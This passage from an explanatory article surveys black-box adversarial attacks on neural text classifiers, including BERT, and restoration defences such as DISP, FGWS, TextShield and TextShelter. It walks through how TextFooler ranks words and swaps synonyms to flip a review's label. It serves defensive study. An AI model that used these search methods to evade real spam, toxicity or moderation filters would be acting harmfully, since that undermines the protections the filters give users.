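# Defending text classifiers against black-box adversarial attacks: restoring the input or strengthening the model

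## Black-box attacks on text classifiers and the two ways to defend

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, forums use them to catch abusive comments, and online shops use them to tell whether a review is favourable. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A developer trains the network on thousands of examples that people have already sorted into categories. The trained network then assigns any new text a probability for each category, and the category with the highest probability becomes the text's label.

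Such networks are often very accurate on ordinary text but brittle on text that somebody has tampered with. Replacing three words of a film review with near-synonyms, or transposing two letters in the right word, can change the label even though no human reader would change their mind. Text altered to cause such an error is called adversarial text. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one motive for altering text this way. Shopping and review apps compute recommendation scores from the sentiment of customers' comments, so a seller could use doctored comments to smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods. Spammers could also alter their messages to get past a filter.

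Defenders can try to undo the attacker's word changes before the text reaches the classifier, which is called restoration, or they can modify the classifier so that those changes no longer affect its output, which is called robustness enhancement.

### What the attacker can see

Call the classifier under attack f (the victim classifier), the original text x, its correct label y and the altered text x′. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of a valid adversarial text:

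- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the label changes;
- Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score the attacker allows.

Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply replace a bad review with a good one. Jin and colleagues add that the altered text should read naturally and that people should still give it its original label. A defence also depends on the correct label staying the same, because if the changes have turned a complaint into praise, the classifier is right to change its answer.

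In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's internal weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see what the classifier returns. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, consider black-box attacks more realistic because companies usually run their classifiers on their own servers. Their example is Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Anyone can query it, but outsiders cannot inspect the model.

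An attacker's options depend on what the classifier returns. Some services return the full set of probabilities. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) shows a commercial sentiment service that gives separate confidence values for positive, neutral and negative. An attack that uses these values is called score-based, or "soft-label" in *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). In a hard-label attack, the attacker gets only the predicted category. Suppose that deleting one word moves the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.80. A score-based attacker learns that the word was important, but a hard-label attacker sees "negative" both times and learns almost nothing, so they can't rank the words one by one as the best-known attacks do.

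An attacker can also avoid making many queries to the victim by building a substitute classifier, finding adversarial texts that fool it, and hoping that they transfer to the victim. Jin and colleagues tested this on long film reviews. They gave texts that had fooled a recurrent neural network to a classifier built on BERT, a large language model that Google released in 2018, and it still labelled 87.9 per cent of them correctly. When they attacked the BERT classifier directly, its accuracy on the same kind of review fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent. Transfer worked better on a task about pairs of sentences, but access to the real victim gives an attacker a clear advantage.

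### One review, step by step

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, has become a standard test for new defences. One of their examples is a sentence from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their recurrent network correctly classified it as negative. TextFooler changed only three words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network then classified the review as positive.

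The search begins by finding out which words the classifier relies on. The attacker deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with what is left, and records the loss:

I(w) = f_y(x) − f_y(x without w)

Here f_y is the probability of the correct label. If deleting the word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With only two labels, this rise equals the fall in the correct label's probability, so the score doubles. The attacker then sorts the words by score and drops function words such as "the" and "in", because replacing them would break the grammar.

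TextFooler next looks for substitutes for the top-ranked word. It finds as many as 50 neighbours in a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, using an embedding designed to put synonyms close together. It keeps only neighbours whose similarity to the original word is above 0.7, then only those with the same part of speech. The maximum length of the resulting candidate list, here 50, is usually written K. The attacker puts each candidate into the sentence, and a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares the new sentence with the old one. If the meaning has changed too much, the attacker discards the candidate without querying the classifier.

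TextFooler tests each remaining candidate on the classifier. If any flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word. The table shows this process for the review. The three replacements are the real ones, but the probabilities, the order of the words and the candidate counts are invented to show the arithmetic.

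| Step | Probability of "negative" | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| Send the original review | 0.95 | 1 |
| Delete each of the 12 words in turn | 0.60 at the lowest, without "contrived" | 13 |
| Try 30 substitutes for "contrived", keep "engineered" | 0.74 | 43 |
| Try 20 for "totally", keep "fully" | 0.58 | 63 |
| Try 25 for "situations", keep "circumstances" | 0.46, so the label flips | 88 |

Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 357 for news items of about 43 words, and 1,134 for full-length reviews of about 215 words. The number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A program can easily send this many queries, but the number matters when a service limits or charges for them, as Li and colleagues point out in the TextBugger paper.

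The ranking step is essential. On the short reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent while changing about one word in six. Replacing the same share of words, picked at random, lowered accuracy only to 68.3 per cent. So the classifier is fairly robust to synonyms in general, but it fails when an attacker searches for and replaces the few words that most affect its answer. A defence has to deal with those words.

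The similarity check stops only some odd replacements. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy on the same reviews further, to 6.2 per cent, but produced replacements that make no sense in context. Even with the check in place, when Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", they got "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Across three datasets, their annotators identified the right sentiment in 79 to 83 per cent of TextFooler's texts, against 90 to 96 per cent of the originals. Jin and colleagues had reported 92 per cent agreement between people's labels for the original and altered reviews, but they were attacking a weaker classifier, which can be fooled with less distortion. Some of these "adversarial" texts have lost their original meaning, so no defence should be expected to classify all of them correctly.

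### Other attacks and the usual test data

Five other attacks appear often in the literature on defence. All of them use scores and search in roughly the same way as TextFooler, by finding the influential words and then trying alterations. They differ mainly in where the alterations come from.

- PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and swaps names for other names of the same type. It decides the order of replacement by combining a word's importance with the damage its best substitute does.
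- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, uses BERT itself to suggest substitutes that suit the context.
- BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, hides a word and has BERT fill the gap, or inserts a new word next to an existing one.
- DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells the important words, for instance by turning "heart" into "herat".
- TextBugger chooses among five small edits: a space inside a word, a missing letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike character ("fo0lish") or a similar word. It looks for the important sentences first, which saves queries on long texts.

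BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. It is therefore good at proposing words that fit the context but bad at telling synonyms from opposites. If an attacker hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad", which is why BAE needs a similarity filter. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible so that BERT's suggestions stay closer to it, and collects suggestions for the whole text in one pass. On full-length film reviews, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries on average, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

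Misspellings work for a different reason. A classifier that looks up whole words in a dictionary treats every string it does not find there as the same "unknown" word, so "herat" carries none of the evidence that "heart" did. Ren and colleagues ruled out misspellings in PWWS because a spelling checker placed in front of the classifier could easily remove them. A spelling checker would not catch a synonym, because it is a correctly spelled word. In one PWWS example, replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changed the classification of a film review from positive, with 97 per cent confidence, to negative.

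Defences have to work against attacks they were not built for, so researchers commonly test them against several attacks. The open-source library TextAttack makes this easier by providing published attacks as ready-made recipes.

The test data are also fairly standard. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) uses four of the five datasets below and gives their average lengths. The average length for IMDB comes from Jin and colleagues.

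| Dataset | What the classifier has to decide | Labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a short passage from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 9 |
| MR | The same, for film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | 22 |
| IMDB | The same, for complete film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| AG News | Whether a news item concerns world affairs, sport, business or science and technology | 4 | 44 |
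| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 34 (both sentences) |

A long review gives the attacker more words to change, but it also gives the defender more intact text to work from. TextFooler needed to change only 6 per cent of the words in an IMDB review to fool BERT, against 17 per cent in the shorter MR reviews. MNLI is difficult for both attacker and defender because a small change of wording can alter the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The change is harmless in a film review, but in MNLI the new sentence may no longer follow from a sentence about a kid.

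### The two goals, written out

The defender receives x′ and wants the label y. Gupta and colleagues write the two ways of getting there as a pair of conditions, which come to this in the notation used above:

**Restoration:** find a map T from texts to texts such that f(T(x′)) = y, with f unchanged.

**Robustness enhancement:** find a new classifier g such that g(x′) = y.

A restoration method would pass the doctored review, with its "engineered circumstances" and characters "fully estranged from reality", through T, which might change "engineered" back to "contrived" and "fully" back to "totally". The old classifier then receives a sentence much like the original, which it classified correctly, and labels it negative. An enhancement method leaves the wording alone and changes the classifier. The developer might train a new one on many doctored reviews with their correct labels, until "engineered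 circumstances" counts against a film about as much as "contrived situations" does. Or the developer could keep the trained network and change how the final label is chosen, for example by taking a vote over several randomly varied copies of the review. This is also enhancement, because g stands for the whole decision procedure, not just the network's weights.

Restoration only needs to produce a text that f labels correctly, even if it differs from the original. If T returns x exactly, the answer is right whenever f was right about x, and Gupta and colleagues train their rewriter with that target. But "completely estranged from reality" would work as well as "totally estranged from reality". This flexibility helps because we can't tell from the doctored review which of several synonyms the critic first wrote.

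Both kinds of defense must also work on unaltered texts, because nearly all texts will be unaltered and the defender does not know in advance which ones are not. So a restoration method also needs f(T(x)) = y for ordinary texts, and an enhancement method needs g(x) = y. If T changes too much, it can damage an unaltered review by "correcting" a word that was unusual but right. If g has learned to treat near-synonyms alike, it can lose distinctions it needs, such as the one between "funny" and "laughable".

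Mathematically, every restoration method is also an enhancement method, because applying T before f gives a single function g from texts to labels. In practice, the two differ in what the defender needs access to. Restoration works on a classifier that the defender cannot retrain, such as one rented from another company, and in principle the same T can serve several classifiers. Enhancement usually requires access to the classifier or its training, but it does not require reconstructing the original text. The two also fail differently, because T can repair a text incorrectly and g can misclassify one. Some methods combine restoration and enhancement, so they do not fit neatly into either category.

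### Other ways of sorting defences

Researchers have not agreed on a single classification of defences, and the terms overlap confusingly. Wang and colleagues divided defences into detection, which tries to spot adversarial texts and keep them away from the classifier, and model enhancement, which covers changes to training as well as testing and verification. They counted spelling checks as detection, although a spelling checker that also corrects errors restores the input. Their coarse categories are understandable because only one of the 47 papers on adversarial text they had collected by late 2019 specialised in defence.

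Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sorted a much larger set of defences into three main groups: adversarial training, certification (proofs that no change of a given kind can alter the label) and "perturbation control", which includes finding and correcting altered words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, divided defences into model enhancement, certified robustness and detection. Yang and Li (2023), who present a method called RAPID in *The Best Defense is Attack*, divided them into adversarial training, adversary reconstruction and a remaining class they call adversarial defence.

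The same method can therefore change category from one paper to the next. Shen and colleagues classify a 2021 technique by Mozes and colleagues, which replaces rare words with more frequent synonyms and checks how the prediction changes, as detection, while Yang and Li classify it as reconstruction. Two of these schemes treat certification as a separate class, but a two-way division places it under enhancement whenever the proof depends on a specially trained classifier or a special voting rule. The two-way division loses some detail, but it sorts every method by a single criterion, whether the method changes the text or what happens to the text afterwards.

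A detector that only rejects suspicious texts meets neither condition above, because it doesn't output a class label. It determines whether somebody has tampered with the text, so its output for the doctored review is "adversarial", not "negative". Shen and colleagues regard the missing label as the central limitation of earlier detection methods.

Even with only two labels, a detector that flags an altered text does not reliably reveal the correct one. If the classifier labels a flagged text "positive", switching the label to "negative" is right only if the attack fooled the classifier. Attacks often fail, and a detector may well flag the failures too; Yang and Li deliberately train theirs on both failed and successful attempts. Switching the label after a failed attack would turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the four labels of AG News, ruling out the classifier's answer still leaves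 three candidates.

Rejecting suspicious text is enough for some purposes. A moderator can read a flagged comment, and a bank can ask a customer to rephrase a message. But every false alarm creates work. Yang and Li report that their detector wrongly flags about 2 per cent of ordinary texts, so a site with a million innocent comments a day would have 20,000 of them for people to review. Most systems also need to classify the flagged text. Shen and colleagues do this by adding a corrector, which replaces the suspicious words with common synonyms and returns the text to the unchanged classifier. Detection then becomes the first half of a restoration method.

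## Restoration by finding and repairing altered words

Restoration avoids retraining the classifier, so it suits a defender who rents one and can't retrain it. Such a defender also rarely knows in advance which attack to expect. Adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on attacked texts, requires both access to the model and a supply of such texts. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) object to it on these grounds in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* that retraining a large model also takes a lot of time and money.

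Keeping the repair model separate from the classifier has other advantages. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that a repair model, besides serving several classifiers, can learn from unlabelled text, which is much easier to collect than text that people have sorted into categories. It also gets more direct feedback, because during training it receives the correct word for every corrupted one, while an adversarially trained classifier receives only a label for the whole text, such as "negative".

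Repair depends on information that survives the attack. An attacker has to keep the text readable, so much of the original meaning remains. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 reviews whose misspellings had fooled a classifier, and 48 still conveyed the original sentiment. Zhou and colleagues assume in their method that the repair does not have to recover the exact words.

This case is stronger for misspellings than for synonyms, which are harder to spot. Most of the methods below learn from examples of attacks or use them to set a threshold, so they assume something about what an attacker will do. The claim that restoration needs no knowledge of the attack is also, then, only partly true.

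### Recognising misspelled words

People can read "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" almost as easily as "Cambridge University". Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) built a spelling corrector on this observation in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. Their network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "Cambridge" and "Cmabrigde" get the same representation. "From" and "form" do too, but the network processes the whole sentence in both directions and uses the other words to choose between them.

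Pruthi and colleagues put a recogniser of this kind in front of several sentiment classifiers. They trained it on film reviews in which they had corrupted the words by swapping two letters, dropping one, adding one or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The recogniser had to output the original words. It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and for anything else its output was "unknown". That matters because rare words give an attacker an opening, and about 5 per cent of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling an unknown word:

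- **Pass-through** leaves the word as it stands, misspelling included.
- **Background** consults a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.
- **Neutral** replaces the word with "a", which carries no sentiment.

The attack then tried every permitted one-letter edit until the label flipped. For two-letter attacks, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second. The table gives the results for a BERT classifier, in per cent.

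| Defence | Words recognised wrongly | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one-letter attack | Accuracy, two-letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training hardly helped, because the retrained classifier did not cope with misspellings of words it had not seen attacked. All three recognisers did much better. Surprisingly, the most accurate recogniser was not the best defence. The neutral version made over 50% more errors than the background version but defended slightly better against attacks.

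Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take a sentence, generate n misspelled versions of it, and pass them all through the recogniser:

sensitivity = average of (number of distinct outputs that reach the classifier ÷ n)

An attacker who tries 100 misspellings gets only as many chances to fool the classifier as there are different sentences in the recogniser's output. BERT breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, so almost every misspelling that the recogniser lets through gives it a different input. For classifiers of this type, 100 misspellings produced about 30 distinct inputs with pass-through, 15 with the background recogniser and 11 with the neutral word. A repair model for this purpose should therefore make few errors and make them consistently.

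The design works best against swapped letters. The neutral version scored 88.3 per cent both on unaltered reviews and under swap attacks, because the recogniser ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so swapping them has no effect. But the test favours the design to some extent, since the attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, or any word shorter than four letters.

Replacing unfamiliar words with a neutral word lowers accuracy when those words matter. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their defence on a task in which BERT decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The neutral version lowered clean accuracy from 89 to 84 per cent because it erased correctly spelled names, while pass-through kept it at 89 per cent. Under two-letter attacks, accuracy was 81.5 per cent with pass-through, 82.5 with the neutral word and 31 with no defence. The one-point difference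 between the two versions is only two of the 200 test pairs, so pass-through looks like the better choice for text full of names.

Like an ordinary spelling checker, none of the three versions targets synonyms.

### Finding words that do not fit

DISP, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tackles misspellings and substituted words together. It splits the work between two models, both built on BERT.

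The first, the perturbation discriminator, reads the whole text and labels each word as altered or unaltered. Zhou and colleagues trained it on texts they had attacked themselves, drawing new examples in every round.

The second, the embedding estimator, hides each word that the discriminator flags and uses the two words on either side to predict its embedding, a list of 300 numbers that represents the word's meaning. A masked language model would normally predict the word itself. In training, the estimator's error is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and that of the true word, so a near-synonym counts as a small mistake. DISP then replaces the flagged word with the word whose embedding is closest to the prediction. To avoid a slow comparison with every word in a large vocabulary, DISP searches a graph that links words with similar embeddings, so the search time grows only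 with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker misspells "original" in a critic's sentence praising "a very original artist". DISP replaces the misspelling with "imaginative" rather than the critic's own word, and the classifier correctly labels the sentence positive.

On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review passages, attacks lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.3 to 63.5 per cent, and DISP raised it to 80.8. Running a spelling checker before DISP raised it further, to 85.0. On the longer IMDB reviews, DISP raised accuracy under attack from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent, close to BERT's 94.3 per cent on unaltered reviews. Zhou and colleagues also trained DISP on IMDB reviews and used it to protect the SST-2 classifier, whose accuracy under attack reached 80.1 per cent. This supports the claim that a defender doesn't need the classifier's own training data, at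 least when both datasets are film reviews.

However, these attacks were much weaker than a guided search such as TextFooler. For each text, Zhou and colleagues generated 50 altered versions and chose one that changed the label, if there was one. Undefended BERT still classified 85.7 per cent of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 13.6 per cent under TextFooler.

Another of their experiments shows where DISP loses accuracy. They kept the discriminator but replaced every flagged word with the true original, as a perfect estimator would. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 80.8 to 84.3 per cent, still eight points short of BERT's clean accuracy. Imperfect replacements therefore lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, and altered words that the discriminator missed account for most of the remaining gap. Finding the altered words is harder than repairing them, especially if the attacker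 uses real words. On SST-2, 96 per cent of the words that DISP flagged had been altered when the attacker swapped two letters of a word, but only 48 per cent when the attacker substituted a word with a similar embedding. DISP also missed nearly half of the words altered by such substitutions.

DISP's repairs typically go wrong in two ways. First, the misspelled word may hold all the sentiment. The rest of "My reaction in a word: disapponitment" could introduce either praise or blame. DISP filled the gap with "that", and the classifier called the review positive. Second, when several words are misspelled, each gap deprives the estimator of context for the others. In a sentence praising a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the attacker misspelled three words. DISP restored "painfully" but turned "funny" into "silly" and "bad" into "one", and the label flipped to negative.

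Later tests with heavier attacks confirm this weakness. In *TextShelter*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made random character changes to a text's influential words until the label changed. On SST-2 sentences attacked this way, a convolutional network, a simpler classifier than BERT, had an accuracy of 59.0 per cent without a defence and 57.2 per cent with DISP. On IMDB reviews, where more intact text remained, DISP raised the network's accuracy from 34.6 to 72.0 per cent.

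### Replacing rare words with common ones

DISP needs two large models to find and repair altered words, whereas Mozes and colleagues use word counts. They noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, a typical word it replaced had occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and a typical substitute about 150 times, even excluding substitutes that never occurred there.

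The gap in word frequency was at least as wide when Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms, so it isn't specific to clever attacks. It seems to come from the synonym lists, where most alternatives to a common word are less common than the word itself. An attacker who uses such lists will therefore tend to leave this trace without meaning to.

Their method, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), reverses the trend. Write φ(w) for the logarithm of the number of times the word w occurs in the classifier's training data. FGWS takes these steps:

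1. Select every word with φ(w) below a threshold δ.
2. Collect its synonyms from WordNet and its six to eight nearest neighbours in a word embedding.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, provided that it is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Classify the old text X and the new text X′, and flag X as adversarial if f_y(X) − f_y(X′) > γ.

Here y is the label the classifier gave to X, which may be wrong, and γ is a second threshold. In the last step, replacing a few rare words with common ones should leave a correct label unchanged but change a label that depends on an attacker's odd substitutes.

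In one of the paper's examples, a RoBERTa classifier, a close relative of BERT, labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9 per cent confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the classifier switched to negative with 56.3 per cent confidence. FGWS found both substitutes rare and replaced them with "smart" and "sweet", which happened to be the original words. The classifier returned to 99.9 per cent positive and 0.1 per cent negative, so its confidence in the negative label fell by 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562. If γ were 0.3, FGWS would flag the text, and the repaired version would already have the right label.

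The same calculation can also flag unaltered text. One unaltered review compares a film to "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno", and the classifier correctly called it negative with 83.6 per cent confidence. Because names and musical genres are rare words, FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". The classifier then called the text positive with 65.7 per cent confidence, leaving 34.3 per cent for negative. This is a fall of 0.836 − 0.343 = 0.493, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the review and the "repair" would give it the wrong label. Words that are close together in an embedding appear in similar contexts but don't always have similar meanings. In another unaltered review, for example, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", just before the word "recommend".

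Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10 per cent of unaltered texts in a validation set. On IMDB, it then detected 76.4 per cent of the successful PWWS attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of unaltered reviews. Rewriting the attacked reviews raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0 to 75.4 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for DISP. The paper's headline detection score (an F1 of 91.4 per cent, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms) slightly overstates FGWS's performance, because it comes from a simple attack that the researchers had also used to tune δ.

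False replacements do less harm overall than the Tony Hawk example suggests. When Mozes and colleagues ran FGWS on ordinary texts and classified the results, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. The drop is larger on SST-2's shorter texts, presumably because a single bad replacement changes a larger share of the text.

FGWS also misses attacks when the substitute is fairly common. One attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings" and flipped the label of an IMDB review. "Ancient" occurs more than 150 times in the training data, so FGWS did not replace it. An attacker who knew about FGWS could choose such words deliberately. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues restricted their attacks to substitutes as frequent as the originals, which left fewer words to choose from and made the attacks much weaker. FGWS might therefore be useful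 even against an informed attacker, but they left the question open.

BERT-Attack is a harder test. It doesn't draw on synonym lists, so it is less likely to introduce rare words. In their TextShield experiments, Shen and colleagues combined FGWS's detector with their own corrector to protect a BERT classifier on AG News. The classifier scored 80.0 per cent under TextFooler but only 46.7 per cent under BERT-Attack.

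*TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that FGWS also has trouble with misspellings, because it can't look up synonyms for a string that isn't a word. The paper says DISP spots misspellings easily but struggles with synonyms, and DISP's own results support this.

### Following the classifier's attention

Frequency is a property of the word alone. TextShield instead looks for the words on which the classifier's answer depends. An attack changes the words with the most influence on the label, and once it has succeeded, the wrong label presumably rests on the new words. Shen and colleagues measure this influence by saliency:

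r = ∂f_y(X) / ∂w

This is the rate at which the probability of the predicted label y changes when the embedding of the word w shifts slightly. It serves much the same purpose as TextFooler's deletion score, but the defender computes it from the classifier's gradients.

A single gradient can mislead, for example when a network is so confident in its prediction that a small change to any one word makes no difference, so TextShield calculates each word's influence in four ways. The first is the plain gradient above, and the second keeps only the gradients that support the prediction. The other two compare the word with a blank reference. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from the blank to the actual word. Each method turns the text into a sequence of scores. A small recurrent network classifies each sequence as coming from an attacked text or not, and a final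 layer combines the four outputs. In tests on AG News with a convolutional classifier, removing any one of the four methods lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 8.9 points.

If the detector finds nothing wrong, the original prediction stands. If it raises an alarm, the corrector picks out words whose plain-gradient score r satisfies

r > β (r_max − r_min) + r_min

and replaces each with its most frequent synonym. The best value of β was 0.4. In a review whose scores ran from 0.02 to 0.52, the cut-off would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.22, and the corrector would replace every word above it.

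TextShield uses the same kind of replacement as FGWS but chooses the words differently. When Shen and colleagues made their corrector replace rare words instead of salient ones, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points, depending on the attack, so the classifier's gradients are a better clue than rarity to which words were altered.

With BERT as the classifier, the full system raised accuracy under TextFooler attack from 28.0 to 86.5 per cent on IMDB reviews and from 45.5 to 89.5 per cent on AG News. It lowered accuracy on clean text by 4.0 points on IMDB and 0.6 on AG News. Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 attacked texts per class, leaving out the attack to be tested. The results are therefore some evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar attacks, although all four attacks in the main experiments replace words with near-synonyms.

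TextShield was also less accurate under BERT-Attack, scoring 63.0 per cent on AG News compared with 89.5 per cent under TextFooler, even though its detector had this time been trained on BERT-Attack examples. The corrector may be partly responsible. If BERT has suggested a word that fits the sentence but means something else, a synonym of that word will not restore the original meaning. The detector also did worse on attacks that rephrase whole sentences. On AG News, its F1 scores for two such attacks were 80.9 and 76.9 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for PWWS.

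TextShield also has only some of the advantages of restoration. It leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs the classifier's gradients, which a company cannot get if it rents the classifier through an ordinary query service.

### Three repairs in sequence

By 2025, the individual methods had gaps that others could fill, so an obvious next step was to combine them. TextShelter, by Chang and colleagues, sends every text through three repairs and needs no access to the classifier.

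**Homoglyph reversal** replaces characters that look like standard ones but have different computer codes. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" on most screens, but a classifier may treat a word that contains it as unknown. The module checks each character's code against a list of ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. If the code is not on the list, the module looks up the character in a dictionary of look-alikes and substitutes the standard one. Chang and colleagues built this dictionary automatically by shrinking an image of each character to a three-by-three grid of grey squares and comparing the grids. The check assumes plain English text, because legitimate accented letters are not on the list either.

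For **spelling correction**, Chang and colleagues extend the semi-character recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues used. Their training errors include changes to first and last letters, which the earlier work had ruled out. They also give the network a contextual embedding, a representation of the word that depends on the whole sentence. Leaving this out lowered accuracy by about 10 points in a test on SST-2. They tried dictionaries of 5,000 to 50,000 words, and performance levelled off at around 20,000. A larger dictionary can also hurt, because the corrector can then turn a misspelled common word into a rare one.

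**Back-translation** translates the text into Chinese and then back into English. Translation systems tend to produce common words, so this can undo a rare substitution without first finding it. For example, if "flick" is translated into the ordinary Chinese word for a film, translating it back will probably produce "film". The systems also use each word's context and tend to replace unnatural phrases with more natural ones. This step comes last because misspellings disrupt translation, while synonyms usually have little effect on it.

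Chang and colleagues tested every combination of the three on SST-2, using a recurrent network as the classifier and attacks that mixed character changes with synonym substitutions. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Modules in use | Unaltered texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 39.7 |
| Homoglyph reversal | 83.2 | 40.1 |
| Spelling correction | 80.5 | 49.9 |
| Back-translation | 84.0 | 59.4 |
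| Homoglyph reversal and spelling correction | 80.5 | 50.1 |
| Homoglyph reversal and back-translation | 84.0 | 60.7 |
| Spelling correction and back-translation | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| All three | 81.7 | 75.2 |

Back-translation helps most, although it rewrites every sentence, like the language-model rewriters in the next section, and doesn't try to locate the altered words. Spelling correction alone adds about 10 points and back-translation alone about 20, but together they add almost 34. This fits the reason for putting translation last, which is that the translator works better on correctly spelled text. Homoglyph reversal adds little here but doesn't harm unaltered texts. The loss in clean accuracy comes from the spelling corrector, which changes some correct words.

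The order of repairs mattered for older methods too. Chang and colleagues tested a recurrent classifier on IMDB reviews with mixed attacks. Its accuracy was 54.4 per cent when they ran Pruthi's recogniser before DISP, and 38.0 per cent when they ran DISP first. TextShelter reached 73.5 per cent on the same task, but only 50.9 per cent with BERT as the classifier.

Chang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their claim that TextShelter's three modules cover every form of alteration an attacker could use. They made the adversarial texts against classifiers and then passed the finished texts to TextShelter, so the attack couldn't search for words that survive translation into Chinese and back. Such words probably exist. One of the PWWS attacks in the FGWS paper changed "hard to resist" to "laborious to hold", and a good translator would preserve the changed meaning in both directions.

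Chinese may not be the best choice of language either. On AG News, a recurrent classifier protected by TextShelter scored 57.2 per cent on attacked texts with Chinese, 58.9 with Italian and 55.4 with Japanese. Italian also lowered the score on unaltered texts the least, from 90.4 per cent without the defence to 89.5, compared with 87.6 for Chinese. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Italian being grammatically closer to English.

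## Restoration by rewriting the whole text

DISP's main weakness was in finding the altered words, and TextShelter gained most from back-translation, which doesn't look for them. Both results suggest that a defense could skip the search and rewrite the whole text. A rewriter doesn't have to identify the words an attacker changed, as long as its version reads like ordinary English and keeps the meaning, but it may also change words that were right.

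### Hiding words at random and filling the gaps

The earliest of these methods borrows an idea from image recognition. A defender can clean a tampered image by adding random noise, which drowns out the attacker's changes, and then removing the noise with a generative model. Li, Song and Qiu (2022) adapted this to text in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that a defence should not rely on knowing the attacker's candidate list, since real attackers don't publish theirs.

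In their method the noise consists of masks, the blanks that a masked language model such as BERT learns to fill. The defender takes these steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming text (Li and colleagues use 10).
2. In each copy, replace some randomly chosen words with masks and insert extra masks at random places between words.
3. Let the masked language model fill every mask.
4. Classify each filled copy x̂ᵢ and average the probabilities:

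S_y = (1/N) × [f_y(x̂₁) + f_y(x̂₂) + … + f_y(x̂_N)]

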